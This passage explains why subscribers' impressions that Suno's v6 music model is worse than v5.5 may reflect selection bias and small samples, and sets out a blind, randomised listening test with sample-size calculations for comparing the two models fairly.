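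Subscribers naturally compare new songs with the old ones they saved. If v6 and v5.5 are equally good and someone compares one new v6 song with 20 saved v5.5 songs, each of the 21 songs is equally likely to be the best. The new song therefore has only a 1 in 21 chance of coming first.

A new song is less likely to beat a subscriber's saved songs if those were the best of a larger set. If a subscriber made 500 songs with v5.5 and kept the best 20, a new song from an equally good model has a 4 per cent chance of beating the worst of those 20.

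This problem would remain even if v6 were the better model. If song quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for both models, and v6 wins 60 per cent of fair comparisons with v5.5, a new v6 song would beat the best of 20 v5.5 songs only about 9 per cent of the time. For the new song to have an even chance, v6 would need to win about 90 per cent of fair comparisons.

Comparing only a few songs is also unreliable. On Artificial Analysis' September ranking, v5.5 led v5 by 34 points, which means listeners would prefer v5.5 about 55 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who compared five pairs of songs would have a 41 per cent chance of preferring v5 in most of them. Many subscribers could therefore honestly report a decline even if a new model were better.

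Other biases can favour either model. People often prefer the louder of two recordings, and they may have grown fond of a song they have played for months. Listeners can judge v6 too generously if they are excited about the launch, or too harshly if they expect dull music. Suno can choose its best v6 results as demonstration songs, so using them in a comparison is no fairer to v5.5 than using saved v5.5 favourites is to v6.

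### How to run a fair test

*Music Arena* (2025), a paper about an open platform for comparing music models, calls listening studies the gold standard but notes that they are expensive and hard to compare, because researchers use different procedures. For v6 and v5.5, a fair procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the prompts before hearing any v6 songs, and include unusual styles as well as pop. Use the same prompt, lyrics and settings for both models wherever possible, with v6's Variety slider at 0.
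2. Use every song each model produces, or pick songs at random. Nobody should choose the better of two versions.
3. Match the loudness without changing the treble, and put the files in the same format.
4. Hide the models' names and randomise the order of the songs.
5. Ask separately which song sounds clearer and which performance is more expressive. To test variety, play several songs by each model, made from the same set of different prompts, and ask which group sounds more alike.
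6. Include a few pairs in which one song is an obviously muffled copy of the other, to check that listeners are paying attention and can hear the difference on their equipment.

The number of comparisons depends on how large a difference the test needs to detect. If p is the true share of comparisons that one model wins, the number needed is approximately

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

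This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when the models are equally good.

| True preference for one model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Since v5.5 would beat v5 only about 55 per cent of the time, a test of v6 should probably aim for at least 780 comparisons to detect a difference that small. Asking three questions increases the chance of at least one false result, and a simple correction for this raises the number to about 1,040.

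The comparisons also need to be independent. If 78 people judge the same ten pairs, they provide 780 answers but only ten examples of each model's work. An unusually good v6 song could influence 78 answers. Using hundreds of different pairs avoids this. Generating v6 songs for 780 prompts would use 7,800 credits, less than one month's Premier allowance.

A subscriber who is sure that v6 sounds muffled could run a small test in which a friend plays 20 pairs of songs, one from each model, and the subscriber says which is v6. Someone who is guessing gets 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high would show that this person can hear a difference, but not that most subscribers would hear it or dislike it.

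### What old songs still make possible

Nobody outside Suno can now give v5.5 a new prompt, so outsiders cannot run the cleanest test, which would give both models the same new prompts on the same day. They also cannot make 100 more v5.5 songs from one prompt to measure how much the songs vary, or add v5.5 songs in styles that few people tried.

Suno left the old songs in users' libraries, so subscribers can run their old prompts through v6 and compare the results. The main difficulty is that users may have deleted their failures, which would make v5.5 look better than it was. Since Suno makes songs in pairs, researchers could favour prompts for which both songs survive and choose one of the two at random. They would need the original files, because a new remaster of a v5.5 song is made with v6.

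Prompts that subscribers had refined for v5.5 would favour that model in a comparison with v6. Researchers could check for this by adding a second set of v6 songs made from prompts rewritten for v6. If v6 lost with the old prompts but not with the new ones, the old prompts would be the likely cause. Researchers should also record when they made the v6 songs, because Suno may have changed the model since September.

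Artificial Analysis may have a better collection of v5.5 songs than any subscriber. It had to obtain songs from v5.5 to rank it, and its current method takes one track for each prompt in a reproducible set. If it kept the v5.5 tracks and can give v6 the same prompts, it could compare the results blind without access to the retired model. Suno could do the same with its own archive, or run v5.5 again privately if it has kept the model.
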